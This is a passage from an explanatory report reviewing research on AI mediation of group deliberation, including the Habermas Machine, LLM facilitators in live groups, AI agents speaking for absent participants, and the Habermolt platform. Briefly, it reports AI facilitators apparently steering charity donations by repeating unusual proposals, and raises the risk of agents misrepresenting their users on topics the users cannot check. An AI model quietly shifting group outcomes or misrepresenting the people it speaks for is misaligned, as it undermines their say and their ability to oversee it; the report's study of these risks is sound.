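They also asked 155 people from outside the groups to rate the statements on nine qualities. These raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement fairly summarised the opinions, included the minority's view, or was polarising. Only the difference in clarity and informativeness would remain significant after a strict correction for asking nine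 questions.

In the paper's summary, Tessler and colleagues give a more favorable account, writing that external judges rated the machine's statements higher for "perceived fairness". The closest result, about the writer's own opinion, concerns whether the mediator seemed impartial. A mediator can seem impartial and still leave somebody out, and the machine had no detectable advantage on the questions directly about leaving people out. With only 155 raters, the study could have missed a small difference in either direction.

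Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that "participants (N = 5734)" preferred the machine's statements and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. That number counts everyone in all of the experiments, but only the 439 people in the contest showed the preference, and only the 155 outsiders rated the statements on those qualities.

### Why people preferred the revised statements

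Participants preferred the revised statements in three separate rounds of data collection, which together involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. This may be because people like things they have worked on. Someone who has just spent several minutes writing a critique may want to believe that it helped.

To rule out effort as the explanation, the researchers compared two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the participants' critiques. Participants preferred the statements that used the critiques, even after an adjustment for length. Everyone had made the same effort, so effort can't explain this preference, and the machine evidently made good use of the critiques.

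### Did anyone change their mind?

People can endorse a shared statement without changing their position on the question. Tessler and colleagues measured changes of position with an index of group agreement. The index is the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points. If one member joins the majority, the split becomes 4–1 and the score rises to 60.

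The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three rounds of data collection, or about eight on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points to a group's index, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in one group out of five. Still, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first round.

Participants reported no change in their views after 60.3% of questions, and a move towards the group's opinion after 30.1%. When asked which text best expressed their current view, however, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion two times out of three. Some may have found the machine's wording better than their own.

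The researchers had another 372 people rate each other's opinions instead of group statements, to check whether reading other people's views had the same effect. Agreement in these groups didn't change. This suggests that the joint statement matters, although these participants also wrote no critiques and so spent less time on each question.

In the contest with the volunteers, members' views converged by a similar amount in rounds that the volunteer won, even though there was no critique round. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the convergence may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever writes the statement. That seems right, but the analysis was exploratory, and members had read the machine's statement in those rounds too. Volunteers may also have more easily won over groups that were already close to agreement. A cleaner test would give some groups only a human mediator and others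 only the machine.

### Where the minority ended up

A statement can win a group's support by favoring the majority. To check whether the machine's statements did this, Tessler and colleagues placed the opinions and statements on their line between "agree" and "disagree", and calculated what weights on the majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and a higher weight of 0.36 in the revised ones.

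If the majority is at +1 on the line and the minority at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42 and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28. The critiques therefore moved the text a little towards the minority. According to the researchers, this happens because the first statement leans towards the majority, the minority objects, and the machine revises the statement to accommodate them.

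However, a statement may fall near the middle of the line either because it includes the minority's conditions or because it is too vague to take a side. The line measures only how far a text leans each way, so "our streets should be safe for everyone" would probably land near the middle.

Meanwhile, participants tended to move in the opposite direction, towards the majority. The majority gained members in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. Concessions in the wording may have made the majority's position easier to accept. For example, Bram might stop opposing the school zone if the group agreed to limit its hours. People in the minority may also have noticed they were outnumbered and given way. Groups shown more majority-leaning statements didn't shift more towards the majority, so repetition alone probably wasn't the cause.

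### A citizens' assembly without the meeting

All of these participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more realistic test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The assembly met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. It had no fact-finding phase or expert witnesses.

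Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this for five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
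| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Agreement within groups rose much as before, and members again preferred the revised statements.

On asylum and national pride, a minority position became a majority one, which would matter to a government that commissioned such an assembly. But every group used the machine, so the results don't show how many people would have changed their views after just thinking about the question for 15 minutes. Random changes, like those among people who watched an unrelated video in the trial by Li and colleagues, would mostly cancel out, but a shift in one direction after reflection would not. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in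 which groups' views shifted.

The assembly shows that the method works about as well with a representative sample as with people who take online surveys for money. It did not test whether the method works when people have more at stake, since nothing in the participants' lives depended on the result.

### What is lost when nobody talks

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, imagines people sitting alone in pods and making policy through the machine. He doesn't think this deserves to be called deliberation. In his view, friction between people is among the most valuable parts of deliberation, because disagreements and emotional reactions help them understand the underlying values. Bram might learn more from Amina's voice as she describes a near miss outside the school than from a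 sentence about child safety. Sætra also objects that Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another.

Tessler has accepted part of this criticism. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) describes a talk at which Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether the machine helps people reach agreement through argument or only collects agreement that already exists. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and acknowledged that it loses emotional cues and personal bonds, but said hybrid methods could keep some of the value of ordinary discussion. The experiments partly answer Marti's question. Some people changed sides, so the machine did more than collect existing agreement, but participants couldn't question each other or reply to arguments.

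In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), members of the team argue that privacy has benefits, since people may be more honest when the rest of the group isn't watching. They also count exclusion as a drawback of meeting in person, because a digital process can include people who would never get a seat at a physical assembly. They consider it an open empirical question whether trust and empathy are essential to a good proposal and to its acceptance afterwards.

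The essay also reports that participants in the original study mostly felt they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt pressure to adopt a view, and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This partly answers Sætra's question about whether people came away understanding their opponents better, though people can learn what their opponents think and still dislike them for it.

The claim about scale rests on less evidence. The experiments used at most five people per statement, and human volunteers were competitive with the AI at that size. The essay warns that a statement for a thousand people might be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether the statement reflected what those people had written. The team suggests splitting 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, and then looking for common ground across the groups.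 Residents could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view held by one person in each group might still disappear at the first level, even though 100 people held it.

### Is agreement the right goal?

Other critics object to the goal of consensus itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe (2025) argues that the Habermas Machine is based on a misreading of Habermas. Volpe says Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as a goal that anyone should steer deliberation towards. A system that optimises for consensus may then make it harder for people to work out their own views together.

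*AI and Democratic Publics* raises the more practical objection that deliberative approaches tend to ignore how organised factions compete for power in politics. If a delivery company and a parents' association are fighting over the speed limit, each may understand the other well and still want to win, so a better-worded statement won't help much.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. People may endorse a statement because they think it describes the outcome of a fair process, even if that outcome is a "settled disagreement". In the later essay, they give the example of a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another. Such a statement could set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation.

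The AI mediator can write a statement that describes a dispute honestly, but that statement will win only if participants prefer it to drafts that play the dispute down. An organiser who wants a description of the disagreement would do better to ask for one, and to have participants judge its accuracy instead of whether they agree with it.

### Can a language model run the discussion?

In a live discussion, a facilitator also has to decide when to speak, to whom, and for what purpose. *Robots in the Middle* (2024) compared language models with human mediators in disputes, using evaluators who didn't know which was which. Evaluators preferred the model's choice of intervention type 22 times and the human's 19 times, with nine ties, a difference too small to show that either was better. 84% rated the model's wording as equal or better, and 60% rated it as better. As in the Habermas Machine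 results, the models' clearest advantage was in writing.

Those evaluators read about other people's disputes. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested facilitation in live groups. In a ten-minute text chat, 281 groups of five each chose a host city for a sporting event. Each member had only some of the facts about the three cities. One city was best given all the facts, but another looked better to each member alone, so the group had to pool what its members knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task.

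Some groups had no facilitator, and others saw a one-time reminder to share information. The rest had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or a person recruited from the same pool as the participants. Both kinds of facilitator got the same core instructions, to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

| | No facilitator | Reminder | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
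| Extra facts shared, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o got groups to share about 2.5 more of the 30 possible facts than human facilitators did. One likely reason is that it called on people by name more often. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Nearly a quarter of the humans never did so. People may find it awkward to single out a stranger who has gone quiet.

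None of this improved the decisions. The differences in the last row could easily be chance, and most groups chose the wrong city even with GPT-4o. The groups needed more help weighing the evidence than sharing it. A simple count of the good and bad facts that members had shared would have pointed 63% of the GPT-4o groups to the right city, but only 23% chose it.

The human facilitators were laypeople, as in the Habermas Machine study. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so for many groups the realistic alternative to an AI facilitator is no facilitator. Most of the newer experiments compare groups that have an AI facilitator with groups that have none.

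### Live facilitation with newer models

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had more success with GPT-5 in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile task about hiring, in which members had to find the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. After each new message, the system scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. It intervened only if one scored above 70. They didn't show GPT-5 the candidates' ratings, so it couldn't give away the answer.

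Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when GPT-5 facilitated. The rate was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. The devil's advocate may have been what the earlier experiment lacked, since its job was to stop groups from settling too soon.

A newer model is only one possible reason for the improvement. The groups were also smaller, and members knew the exact rule for identifying the best candidate. In addition, a group succeeded only if all three members agreed on the right candidate, so it failed if two found that candidate and the third held out. Facilitated groups had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously, which alone can raise the score.

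These tasks have a correct answer, unlike the choice of a speed limit. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain et al., 2026) describes an experiment closer to a political decision. Groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities in five-minute sessions, and their choices determined where $7,200 in real donations went. Each member divided the money privately before and after the discussion, so the researchers could measure how much closer the members' divisions had become.

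In the larger of the two studies, 675 people tried three kinds of discussion: one without a facilitator, one in which Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised, and one in which it looked for common failures such as premature agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after a first-round discussion was already 91 out of 100. A dispute that divides a town would be a harder test and might show a benefit.

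The facilitators did affect where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, got 5.5 percentage points less in groups with the failure-spotting facilitator and 3.8 points less in groups with the summarising one. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more official by repeating them. A human who summarises can do the same, but the study had no human facilitators, so it is unclear whether people would do it less.

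### Trust in the mediator, and in each other

Participants in the charity experiment clearly preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. By the researchers' measure, the discussion was no more inclusive, since speaking turns were no more evenly spread than before. People also wrote slightly fewer messages. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". People may value being acknowledged in a summary even if they don't speak more, but a council shouldn't treat satisfaction with the process as proof that everyone had a say.

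Trust in the machine could also have influenced the ratings in the Habermas Machine study. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025), Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have thought the system more objective than it was because they didn't understand the choices behind it, such as the ranking method. Sætra raises a similar concern and suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they are attributed to a machine or a person. If the label made a large difference, some of the machine's 56% would reflect its reputation for neutrality, and it could lose that support once people learned who had trained it and how.

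There is less research on trust between participants. Alsobay and colleagues asked people whether they would rather repeat the task with the same group or a new one. Between 77% and 80% chose the same group, with no significant difference between groups that had a human facilitator, an AI facilitator or none. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants were strangers with no history of conflict who had discussed an imaginary sporting event for ten minutes.

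In their later essay, members of the Habermas Machine team suggest that a human facilitator could use the machine to produce drafts and edit them before the group sees them. This would combine the machine's skill at writing with a person's presence in the room. They also accept that a proposal with broad support may fail in practice if people don't trust one another. For example, Bram might endorse a lower speed limit during school hours but ignore it if he expects every other driver to do the same.

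## Can an AI agent stand in for an absent participant?

The mediators in those experiments relied on people writing, rating and replying for up to an hour. If Bram is out delivering parcels when the town holds its discussion, an AI representative could write in his place. This is harder than predicting how he would rate a draft, because the agent has to produce its own text, which changes the drafts that everyone else responds to.

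### What a representative has to match

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue that an obvious test, whether the agent writes what Bram would have written, is both too strict and too weak. Several of them also worked on the Habermas Machine.

The test is too strict because much of a person's wording may not matter. Suppose Bram would have complained that "the schools are shut at night, this is daft", and his agent writes that the limit should not apply when schools are closed. The mediator would probably revise the draft the same way for either critique. Comparing only the relevant content would be enough, but it can seldom be separated cleanly from the style.

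Comparing each of an agent's replies separately with what the absent participant said in the real conversation is too weak a test, because it doesn't measure how small errors compound. An agent that responds as the participant would 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten exchanges without a departure (0.95¹⁰). A departure in the second exchange also changes what people are discussing in the third.

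Jarrett and colleagues instead judge a representative by its effect on the outcome. Their definition needs a few symbols:

- π* is how the real participants behave, meaning what each would write in any situation.
- π̃ is the same group's behaviour with agents in place of one or more members.
- τ is the mechanism, such as a mediator that turns contributions into a new draft.
- ω is the final outcome, which can vary because neither people nor language models always write the same thing.
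- gᵢ(ω) is the payoff of the outcome to participant i, such as how strongly they would agree with it.

The agents are good representatives if, for every participant i:

E[gᵢ(ω) | π*, τ] = E[gᵢ(ω) | π̃, τ]

Jarrett and colleagues call AI agents representationally equivalent to the absent people they stand in for if everyone can expect to be as satisfied with the final statement as if those people had taken part themselves. They also define two stricter versions. The strictest requires an agent to use the same words as the person in every situation, and the other requires it to have the same effect at every step. An agent that meets the strictest version meets the other two, but an agent can produce the same expected satisfaction without copying the person's words.

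For agents that fall short, they measure the size of the gap:

gap(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

The function Q scores the outcome for each participant, and L measures how far apart the two lists of scores are. The maximum is the worst case among a chosen set of mechanisms and scoring functions.

Suppose that when Bram argues for himself, the group settles on the school-hours plan, which he rates 5, 60% of the time and on 30 km/h everywhere, which he rates 1, 40% of the time. His expected payoff is 3.4. His agent gives way a little sooner and gets the school-hours plan only half the time, so his expected payoff falls to 3.0. The gap is 0.4 points, even if every message the agent wrote sounded like him.

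How strict the definition is depends on which scoring functions and mechanisms the two sets contain. With a single scoring function, an agent that always gets Bram a 4 looks the same as one that gets him a 7 half the time and a 1 the other half. Using a single mechanism is worse, because if the mediator gives Bram's critique no weight, an agent that writes nothing counts as representing him perfectly. Taking the worst case over several mechanisms guards against this, provided at least one of them takes account of what he writes.

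### A test on critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine experiments. The data covered 2,290 participants in 1,662 episodes, with three to five people discussing one question in each. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a person's critique of a draft. Each model's input was the question, the draft, the person's opinion on that question, and their opinions and critiques on other questions from the same session.

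The test used 330 episodes whose participants and questions had not appeared in training. Agents' critiques replaced those of one randomly chosen member or of the whole group, and the mediator revised the draft using the agents' critiques. A payoff model, also built on Chinchilla, predicted how much each replaced person would agree with the new statement. An LLM judge compared the new statement with the one produced from the real critiques.

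Predicted payoffs fell little or not at all when fine-tuned agents replaced one member or everyone, but fell significantly with untuned models. Fine-tuning probably helped partly by teaching the models what a critique looks like, since the 30-billion-parameter model stopped improving after ten training steps of 128 critiques each, and the untuned models tended to ramble. Information about the individual also helped. A small model given a person's opinions and critiques on other questions predicted their real critiques much better than one given only their demographics, and adding demographics to those texts made hardly any difference.

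The LLM judge's results were more mixed. When one member was replaced, it rated the agents' statements about equally close to the original whichever model had written the critique, and even the weakest agent scored only 13 points below the ceiling. When everyone was replaced, that agent's shortfall grew to 30 points, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that a single member is easy to replace because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. Bram may be the only courier in his group, so the mediator might disregard his views even if his agent expressed them accurately, and the small shortfall from replacing one member is little evidence of how well the agent represents him.

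One of their examples shows how much help the agents had. A participant, noting that they had raised the point earlier, worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The small fine-tuned model wrote only that it agreed with the draft. The large one wrote that the tax should not be so severe that people leave. This matched the participant's objection, but the model could read the participant's own opinion on the same tax.

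The experiment replaced only the critique step, so people wrote all the opening opinions. Bram's agent would have to write his opinion too, perhaps from an old interview about parking. The agents also acted only once, so their errors could not compound, although compounding errors were half the argument for the new definition. No participant judged the critiques or the resulting statements. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They built their agents for simulation, so that designers could test a procedure cheaply before using it with people, and they warn against substituting such agents for human accountability.

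### A thousand deliberations without an argument

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested agents that take over the whole discussion. In their system, developed at Google DeepMind, an agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a group of other agents, while a separate model, the Policy Writer, drafts and revises the group's policy.

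In the first test, a language model wrote backstories for 368 invented Americans and played each of them in the interviews. In each of 1,000 deliberations, a group of five agents wrote a policy of three to ten rules for AI swarms, which are large numbers of AI agents working together. The agents agreed so readily that every deliberation ended at the earliest round the system allowed. Each simulated person then judged their own group's policy and one from a group in which they had no agent.

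| | Own group's policy | Another group's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the rule they most wanted | 90% | 69% |
| Represented their perspective (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 3.97 |

The 90% is less impressive than it looks. In more than two-thirds of cases, the simulated people found their favourite rule in a policy from a group that had no agent representing them (right-hand column). Adding their agent raised the figure by about 21 percentage points. Many of the policies were also similar, and 916 of the 1,000 required human approval for some kinds of action. A list of up to ten rules can include nearly everyone's favourite, much as all three residents could agree that their streets should be safe for everyone. Language models also played both the agents and the people they represented, and these simulated people may be easier to satisfy than real ones.

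Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task in which giving one person more of what they want leaves another with less. Each group had to divide a fixed budget, in percentage points, among four priorities, so any increase for one had to come from the others. When the topic was AI and privacy, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, using as little data as possible, and paying people for their data.

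### The trial with 746 people

Anthis and colleagues first used simulated people to study what gives an agent influence over the budget. They then ran a preregistered trial with 746 Americans recruited through an online platform. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a randomly chosen AI policy topic, and then compared them on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Process | What the participant did | Who discussed the budget | Average satisfaction |
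|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued in a group chat | The participant and four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representation | Answered an interview | The participant's agent and other AI agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Answered an interview | Nobody; one model wrote the budget | 6.1 |

The label "direct discussion" can mislead, because the other four members were AI agents playing invented people. No group in the trial contained two humans, so the 7.6 is a rating of discussion with AI agents. When the researchers asked participants to compare agent representation with a discussion among people, opinions split evenly, but participants had to imagine the discussion among people.

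Participants also rated how fair and ethical each process was. Direct discussion and agent representation both scored higher than the single AI and did not differ significantly from each other. The 95% confidence interval for direct discussion's advantage over agent representation ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, which allows for a small advantage but rules out a large one.

Anthis and colleagues write in their summary that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Agents closed only 53% of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points) on the ten-point scale in the table, and about 40% in the ratings people gave during a process. Being represented by an agent was better than leaving everything to one model on all three measures, but how close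 it came to taking part directly depends heavily on the measure.

Participants also stated their preferred budget before and after each process. On average, it changed by 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and by 13.9 after agent representation. The difference is statistically significant but small, so people might be able to learn nearly as much from their agent's discussion as from their own. Comments such as "I felt like my agent was steamrolled" suggest that participants followed what their agents were doing. Some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency, though, since people in the trial by Li and colleagues changed their ratings after watching an unrelated video.

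Participants preferred direct discussion even though they generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't say. Adjusting for those two judgements barely changed the gap in satisfaction, so inaccurate agents don't seem to explain the preference. Some participants commented that they had no agency or that they wanted more human involvement after the interview. Others disliked how readily their agent gave way, and people whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion. A few found direct discussion harder because they couldn't keep up with the bots.

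This shows a limit in the definition from Jarrett and colleagues. The payoffs in their formula depend only on the final outcome, so an agent that secured the same statement Bram would have secured would count as a perfect representative. If Bram also values having his say, he loses something the formula doesn't measure, and making the agent more accurate wouldn't fix that.

### Agents built from a public record

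Lawmakers leave behind far more evidence of their views than Bram does. In another chapter of the thesis that tested digital twins of Brazilian voters, Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using their votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023. A language model turned each lawmaker's record into a knowledge graph, a network that links documents, policies, votes and the people those policies affect. An agent could then look up what its lawmaker had supported and trace a claim to its source.

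The agents of each party discussed 12 legislative projects that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. Gudiño-Rosero fixed each agent's position for or against a project to its lawmaker's recorded vote, so the agent had to supply only the reasons. A mediator then wrote four short candidate statements, and the agents rated them and gave feedback. This process went on for five rounds.

He compared the results with the party's press release on the same project. Lawmakers who tended to vote alike formed a faction. A text covered a faction if the faction's agents gave it an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5 for representing their view. A project counted as an improvement if the mediator's statements covered clearly more factions than the press release did.

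| Party | Improvements, rated by agents | Improvements, rated from speeches | Correlation of the two kinds of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | not stated |

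The agents rated the mediator higher in 47 of 62 cases. But the same agents had given the mediator five rounds of feedback, and the people who wrote the press releases had received none. Press releases also serve other purposes. As Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges, a party may leave out its internal disagreements to look united before a vote.

The last two columns come from a check on the agents. Gudiño-Rosero had a language model produce a second set of ratings from speeches the agents had not seen, in which the same lawmakers discussed these projects. For the Social Democrats, the two sets of press release ratings agreed fairly well. For the Centre and the conservative Swiss People's Party, they were barely related. He suggests that conservatives' views may be more varied, or that their speeches more often describe how things are than call for a particular policy. He doesn't rule out bias in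 the model's training data. Whatever the cause, a parliament that relied on such agents would represent left-wing lawmakers more accurately than right-wing ones.

No lawmaker rated the statements, so the study shows that agents can draw reasons from a long public record, but not whether lawmakers would recognise those reasons as their own. Bram is in an even weaker position because he has no recorded vote to constrain his agent and no speeches to check it against.

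### The case for sending an agent

The main argument for delegation is that people have little time. Low and colleagues built their platform because human attention limits how many people can deliberate, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that agents that have learned their users' preferences could attend public processes the users would otherwise miss. Groups using the Habermas Machine needed about an hour for three questions. At that rate, 50 local questions a year would take Bram nearly 17 hours. If an agent handled them and he spent five minutes checking each result, he would need about four hours.

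Agents might also make up for low turnout. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Artificial delegates learned from people's past votes and then voted on behalf of absent residents, and the results matched those under full turnout. Delegates could similarly correct the skew in an online consultation where supporters of a lower speed limit were more likely to take part. But they need past votes to learn from, so this would not work for residents who have never taken part.

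Anthis and colleagues add two kinds of discussion that most people can't join. Some are so technical that participants would need training first. Others depend on confidential information that a company or government won't publish but might let an agent read. Their trial tested neither, since they worded the topics for people without technical knowledge. Agents may therefore be more useful in such discussions than the trial could show, or they may be worse, because a person who doesn't understand a subject has few preferences for an agent to represent.

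### The case against

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to help citizens deliberate but not to speak for them. They argue that the benefits of deliberation, such as greater empathy and having to justify one's views to others, come from taking part, and that a more efficient route to the same agreement would lose them. They would use AI to help find, translate and summarise information, but leave the slow work of weighing it to people.

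A problem could arise if someone showed Bram's agent, rather than Bram himself, that his arithmetic was wrong and the lower limit would delay him by four minutes a day, not half an hour. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, agents could adjust the position they argued for if the discussion disproved the person's reasons. They had to present the new position as what the person might think, and could neither claim that the person had changed their mind nor accept a proposal for them. Under those rules, Bram's agent could tell the group that he might well accept the limit if he saw the figures.

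That prediction is probably correct and useful to the group. But Bram still believes he will lose half an hour a day, and when the new signs go up he will think his agent betrayed him. Sending him the calculation would help if he reads it.

Enríquez and colleagues also worry that people who delegate forming opinions will get worse at it and end up with less coherent preferences. This would also make an agent less useful, because it relies on Bram having views to report. If he stops thinking about local questions, his next interview will give it less information.

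Their evidence from experiments on delegation is less relevant. They cite Mooers and colleagues (2024) on liquid democracy, in which people can pass their vote to someone they trust. Delegation did worse there than both having everyone vote and letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate, and influence became concentrated in a few hands. Neither problem applies directly to personal agents, because each agent represents one person and is supposed to vote as that person would. Judging whether an agent is any good could still be difficult. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* points to another risk, since some research finds that people behave more selfishly, or even cheat, when they act through a delegate.

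The two sides often compare delegation with different alternatives. Enríquez and colleagues compare it with taking part, as did the trial with 746 people. For a resident who would never have come, the alternative is having no voice at all, and the trial had no group whose members went unrepresented. An agent that loses some of the benefits of deliberation might still be much better than no representation. But once agents are available, some people who would have come will send one instead. A council might also stop paying for assemblies if it can get 10,000 agents' views overnight. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that laws will be needed to keep people involved in important decisions when there is competitive pressure to replace them.

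The researchers who build AI representatives mostly don't let them make the final decision. Gudiño-Rosero never lets his lawmaker agents vote, and says their output should not be treated as accountable political judgement. A town could likewise let agents write opinions and critiques but ask residents to vote on the final text themselves. Voting would take Bram a few minutes and give him a chance to object before the decision. If he didn't vote, the council could report how many people had approved the text and how many had only been represented by an agent in the discussion.

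This safeguard works least well for confidential topics, which Anthis and colleagues see as one of the main uses for agents. If the council's agents discussed an unpublished police report on road deaths, Bram's agent could read the report but Bram couldn't. He might receive a final text without the reasons behind it, and have no way to tell whether his agent had argued as he would have. Voters face a similar problem with politicians on secret committees, but they can vote out a politician whose general conduct they distrust. Bram could switch to another agent, but he would be no more able to check that one.

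## What happened when agents deliberated for users on a public platform?

Low and colleagues set up Habermolt in 2026 as a research experiment on how well AI agents can learn people's preferences and reach consensus online. Users can see and change everything their agents write for them, which makes the agents easier to check. By the time of the team's paper in May 2026, the platform had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 17 opinions per deliberation and 15 per agent. It had about as many participants as a large citizens' assembly, but most of them were absent while their agents took part.

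### One user's path through the site

If Bram joins, he can create an agent on the site or connect one he already runs with OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. A Habermolt agent starts by interviewing him in a casual chat. Its instructions are to keep messages to one to three sentences, ask one question at a time, and save anything meaningful it learns about his values to a memory. This memory is a plain text document that the agent uses in every deliberation and that Bram can edit.

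The agent chooses what to ask, and the question can affect the answer. Low and his co-founder Oscar Duys illustrate this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026). A parent asked about children's mental health online leans towards banning social media for under-15s, but leans against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Low and Duys did not measure the effect.

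After the interview, the agent can work without Bram:

1. It wakes on a schedule that he sets, called a heartbeat, and looks through the open deliberations. It joins those where it judges that its memory is good enough to represent him.
2. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from its memory.
3. It reads everyone's opinions and may propose a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing.
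4. It ranks all the candidate statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner from the agents' rankings.
5. Once a week, Bram gets an email about one of the agent's recent actions, with a link to a page where he can edit the text, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

Bram can also send his agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews him about the topic first.

A language model chooses what goes in the email by scoring each action Bram hasn't reviewed for the risk that it misrepresents him. The riskiest action becomes the headline. The model scores an action by comparing it with the agent's memory, which may be wrong. If the memory wrongly records that Bram opposes all speed limits, an opinion that repeats the mistake will look safe, and the email will probably be about something else.

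### Why the result is never final

Agents can join Habermolt and add statements at any time, without rounds or fixed groups. The Schulze method requires a complete ranking from every agent, so when a new statement comes in, the site inserts it at the median rank of each agent's existing list and recalculates the winner. If Bram's agent has ranked four statements, the new one goes in third place. The agent can move it at a later heartbeat.

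A statement can win from the median, which Low and colleagues call an unbiased starting position. In the earlier example with nine residents, four ranked Everywhere first, three ranked Schools first and two ranked Crossings first. If the site put a fourth draft second on all nine lists, the draft would beat Everywhere by 5 votes to 4, Schools by 6 to 3 and Crossings by 7 to 2, and become the consensus statement before the residents' agents had assessed it. This is less likely with more statements, because a popular one will be in the top half of most lists, ahead of anything inserted in the middle.

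How much this matters depends on whether agents return to rank statements added later. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation, which they take as evidence that agents rarely revise their rankings. If this means that agents never ranked a second time, late statements kept the places the site gave them.

The winner can also change whenever someone edits an opinion or a ranking, and a deliberation stays open until its creator closes it. A council that used such a site would have to announce a closing date in advance. Otherwise, it could close the deliberation while its preferred statement was winning.

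### How much the opinions had in common

Low and colleagues don't have a direct measure of fidelity, so they measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings. The comparison covers 906 opinions.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Opinions | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by an agent hosted on Habermolt | 766 | 0.745 |
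| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

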